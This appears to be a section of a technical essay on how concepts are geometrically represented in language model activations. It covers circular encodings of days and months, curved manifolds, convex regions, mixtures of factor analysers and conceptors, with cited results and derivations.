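Any set of vectors lies in some affine subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. A concept fits the affine definition poorly when many vectors that are not instances also satisfy its equations. This happens, for example, when the instances lie on a curve.

### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt each activation from one group at a time. For some groups in GPT-2, the rebuilt activations formed circles on which the days of the week, the months or the years of the twentieth century appeared in order.

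Two unrelated quantities, such as latitude and longitude, also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues scored each group on two measures. The *separability index* is the mutual information between two perpendicular coordinates, minimised over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that lie within a narrow band around a single line. It is high if the plane combines features that never occur together. A circle has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 groups ranked on a combination of the two, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

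Some models also compute with these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days.

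To find the equations of a circle, write the vector at angle θ as

x(θ) = c + cos θ · u + sin θ · v,

where c is the centre and u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose aᵀx = b holds all the way round. Adding the equations for two opposite points gives 2aᵀc = 2b, so the centre satisfies the equation as well. Subtracting aᵀc = b from the equations at 0 and 90 degrees leaves aᵀu = 0 and aᵀv = 0. Every point of the plane therefore satisfies the equation, and the smallest affine subspace that contains the circle is its whole plane. Three days are enough to give the same plane, because no line contains three points of a circle.

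With d = 4,096, the days satisfy 4,094 independent equations. All of them are true, but they also hold at the centre, which is equally far from every day, and at points a thousand radii away. The missing condition is quadratic:

(uᵀ(x − c))² + (vᵀ(x − c))² = 1.

Each day of the week can still be defined as an affine subspace. Monday might satisfy uᵀ(x − c) = 1 and vᵀ(x − c) = 0, and the other days would satisfy the same equations with different values on the right-hand side. "Day of the week" is then a concept of constraint rank 2 with seven valuations, much as mammals and birds are two valuations of "kind of animal". Only the category of all days is not flat, for the same reason that "or" fails. However, this approach requires a separate list of the valuations that occur. If the definition includes the circle itself, linear equations alone no longer define the concept.

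### Why text produces circles

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to how often pairs of months occur together in text, which depends only on the interval between them. In a 12 × 12 table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any symmetric table of this kind are the waves cos(2πkn/12) and sin(2πkn/12), where n is the number of the month. Word vectors whose inner products approximate the table use the leading waves as coordinates. The slowest pair, k = 1, puts the months on a circle.

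Waves that repeat more than once per cycle bend the circle out of its plane. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B bend into a third dimension, which is not visible in the usual two-dimensional plots. If waves of every frequency were present, the twelve months could span eleven dimensions.

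Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months persists at moderate embedding dimensions even without the sentences in which two months occur together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including the transpositions and inversions of musical chords.

### One number in several dimensions

A concept described by a single number can also span many dimensions. For example, no plane contains the curve (t, t², t³), because the equation a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³ = b has at most three solutions unless a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all zero. The smallest affine subspace containing the curve is therefore the whole three-dimensional space, even though t alone determines each point. In such cases, the dimension of the subspace overstates the number of ways in which instances of the concept can vary.

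In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a curve of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines at a fixed width, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break. A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, which suggests an atomic concept. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the six-dimensional component with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

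Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a single line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much of the space. Modell and colleagues point out that a curve also makes more functions linearly readable. A linear readout can obtain only multiples of t plus a constant from a straight line, but any cubic polynomial in t from the curve (t, t², t³).

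The spacing along a curve can also differ from the obvious scale. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve have a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, so consecutive recent years are further apart than consecutive earlier ones.

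A defender can still describe each point of a curve by linear equations. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a probe that searches for functions f₁, f₂, … of a concept's value z that are linearly readable:

wₖᵀx + βₖ ≈ fₖ(z).

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The first five functions together approximately separated the decades. Adding vectors that trace the fitted curve also influenced which release year the model gave. "Released in 1985" thus becomes five linear equations whose coefficients are the same for every year and whose right-hand sides are f₁(1985) to f₅(1985).

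Each year still has its own flat subspace, while the valuations of successive years form a curve. But the constraint rank then depends on how many functions one keeps. For places in the United States, Modell examined 32 functions, although latitude and longitude are enough to identify a place.

### Inside the circle and between the days

The curve matters more because the extra points in the plane can disrupt the model's output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B from one day's average to another's, either along a straight line, which stays inside the affine subspace, or along a fitted curve. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line.

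The table gives the accumulated distance between the model's outputs on each path and its ordinary outputs.

| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The equations hold just as well on the straight path, but the outputs there are about 2.6 to 3 times as far from normal. This is good evidence that the flat subspace includes too much.

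Not every point on the curve necessarily has a meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the ring of days at layer 2 of the same model. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also found that small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least in seven regions, one for each day, that extend outwards from the ring like spokes.

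Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring also encoded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas steps of the same length off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

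The affine account fits seven separate states better than it fits a continuous circle, because it can give each day its own valuation. But days may be unusual in having only seven values, and concepts with more values, such as ages or colours, might fill the gaps between the states. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the model's scores for the names of the days explain much of the sensitivity pattern.

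Gupta and colleagues' analysis of web text is harder to reconcile with fixed equations. Activations for the same day of the week were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and found that context mostly shifts the whole ring. Once they subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii.

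The differences between days are therefore much more stable than the days' positions. If the valuation b varied with the context, one could no longer tell whether an activation satisfies Monday's equations without knowing where its context had moved the ring.

### Convex regions and prototypes

An affine subspace extends to infinity, but the activations of a real model do not. This is why Appapogu and colleagues had to choose how far from the offset to sample. One remedy is to replace the affine hull of a concept's examples with their *convex hull*. Both consist of the points

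w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,

where p₁, …, pₙ are the examples. The convex hull also requires every weight to be at least zero. With two examples, the affine hull is the whole line through them and the convex hull is the segment between them.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that concepts are convex regions in the embedding space of DINOv2, an image model that computes a vector for each small patch of a photograph. Under the paper's *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, each vector is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of landmarks called *archetypes*. For example, a patch's vector might be the sum of a point in an "animal" region, near the rabbit archetype, and a point in a "position" region. The *Minkowski sum* of two regions is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other.

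Attention gives a reason to expect this structure. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with softmax weights that are positive and add up to 1, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer then adds the outputs of several heads. But the averaged vectors depend on the input, so this argument gives a convex region for each input and does not show that a concept keeps the same region across inputs.

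The experimental evidence is preliminary. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the vectors at least as well as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, but each image had its own archetypes, while the autoencoder used the same features for all images. Straight lines between vectors left the region where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. This is evidence against both a single convex region and a flat subspace, although a sum of regions with only a few active at a time could produce the same result.

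Fel and colleagues also prove that the final vectors generally do not determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so the same vectors could come from two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two each.

The convex hull of the days of the week still contains the centre of their circle, so replacing the flat subspace with a convex hull does not exclude that point. Convex hulls also make small samples harder to use, because the convex hull of fifty words lies inside their affine hull and therefore excludes at least as many new members of the category.

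One defense of using equations is that the factor p(z) in the noise model of Rajendran and colleagues already limits the subspace. This works as long as no real input lies beyond the concept's boundary. If some inputs satisfy all the equations but lie too far out to be instances, the equations alone no longer define the concept, because membership also depends on the boundary.

A *prototype* account goes further and defines a concept by closeness to a typical example p. Appapogu and colleagues see some support for this in the importance of the offset for steering. When there are several prototypes, x is closer to p than to q if

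2(p − q)ᵀx > ‖p‖² − ‖q‖².

Assigning vectors to the nearest prototype thus divides the space by hyperplanes, and each concept becomes an intersection of half-spaces.

A single point is also an affine subspace, with constraint rank d, so d equations with a large allowance for noise could describe a prototype. Every concept would then have the same rank, and only the amount of noise in each direction would distinguish broad concepts from narrow ones.

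### Local patches

A curved category can be almost flat within each small region, because a small piece of a curve is nearly straight. If we replace a circle with seven equal straight segments between points on it, the largest error is about 10 per cent of the radius. With 14 segments it is 2.5 per cent, and with 28 it is 0.6 per cent.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply this idea to whole layers with *mixtures of factor analysers*. The model divides the activations into K regions and fits a separate factor analysis to each. Each region is thus a noisy affine subspace, with its centre μₖ as the offset and the columns of a matrix Wₖ as the free directions. Its covariance matrix is WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. The density of all activations is

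p(x) = ∑ₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ),

where πₖ is the overall share of region k and N is the normal density. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that x belongs to region k is the k-th term divided by the sum.

Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per mixture and no concept labels. Some regions covered a single word in various contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. Themes often extended over several regions. Of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent shared a theme with all three. Happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

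In one test, a method has to find the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, such as a city's continent, so that changing this part changes the model's answer. Another test does the same for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table compares the mixtures with sparse autoencoders and with DAS, which uses labels to train a single subspace for the task. Each entry gives the percentage accuracy for Gemma, then Llama.

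| Information | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Position of the answer | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the autoencoders throughout, but a single trained subspace outperformed the mixtures in six of the eight comparisons. Local patches therefore help find concepts without labels, but a global subspace often works at least as well once the concept is known.

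In Gemma, using only the centres of the regions gave nearly the same accuracy for continent, language and country, but accuracy for the position of the answer fell from 80 to 39 per cent. Information about the first three thus depends mainly on which region an activation is in, while information about the position of the answer also depends on where the activation lies within the region.

Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered models better than autoencoder features did in most settings, with about twice the median score in Gemma. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better still. The mixture in MAXBENCH may have done poorly in some models because Appapogu and colleagues selected only one region for each concept, which cannot cover a theme that spans many regions.

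When a concept is divided into local patches, each patch has its own set of linear equations. If "emotion" consists of twenty patches, it has twenty matrices and twenty valuations. These mixtures also do not measure specificity, because Shafran and colleagues fixed the number of free directions at ten for every region.

Enough patches can also approximate almost any shape, and with one patch per instance they only list the examples. With 32,000 regions, the centres and directions for one layer of Llama take about 1.4 billion numbers. The claim that a concept is locally flat is informative only if a few patches fitted to some of its instances also describe new ones.

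### Degrees of membership

Concepts can apply by degree. Penguins are less typical birds than robins, and a text can express more or less certainty that an event is on Monday. Gupta and colleagues found that wording such as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved activations inwards along one of the two days' spokes. When the wording gave both days equal weight, activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it expressed certainty.

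The noise model of Rajendran and colleagues, which gives imperfect instances a lower weight, can account for some of this. But the activations for uncertain days shift systematically inwards, which symmetric errors around a fixed valuation would not cause. One could keep the equation for the spoke's direction and let the distance from the centre vary. But the line through Monday's spoke continues past the centre to a point between Thursday and Friday, so the definition would also need an inequality.

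Directions can be a matter of degree too. A projection onto ten principal components keeps the tenth completely and discards the eleventh, even if their variances are almost equal. *Conceptors*, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014 for controlling recurrent neural networks, replace this cut-off with a gradual one. Let R be the average of xxᵀ over a concept's vectors. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

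average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term rewards C for reproducing the vectors, and the second keeps it small. Setting the derivative to zero gives CR + α⁻²C = R, so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The conceptor scales a vector's component along each eigenvector of R by s/(s + α⁻²), where s is the eigenvalue. This factor is close to 1 for directions in which the concept varies a lot and close to 0 for those in which it hardly varies. The *aperture* α sets where the transition lies. The smoothed projectors of Moreira and colleagues have the same form.

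The original conceptors correspond to subspaces through the origin. An affine version subtracts the concept's mean m first and maps x to m + C(x − m). The sum of the factors acts as a graded subspace dimension, and d minus this sum acts as a graded constraint rank. The matrix I − C gives a graded version of "not".

The conceptor grades directions but uses the same matrix for every member. To compare a robin with a penguin, we would have to measure how much the conceptor removes from each, for instance by the length of (I − C)(x − m).

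A conceptor is still compatible with a flat subspace observed with noise. If the exact vectors have mean zero and covariance R, and each observation x adds independent noise of variance α⁻² in every direction, then Cx is the best linear estimate of the exact vector. The eigenvalues determine whether there is a definite subspace behind the noise. The table gives the graded dimension for two concepts in three dimensions.

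| Eigenvalues of R | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 0 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 9, 1, 1/9 | 1.50 | 2.39 | 2.91 |

The first concept is a plane, and its graded dimension settles at 2 as the aperture increases. The graded dimension of the second rises towards 3 without first settling at a lower value. The second concept is better described as an ellipsoid, with a width in each direction, than by a count of equations. The language subspaces that Punglia and colleagues estimated resemble this second case because they also had no clear cut-off.
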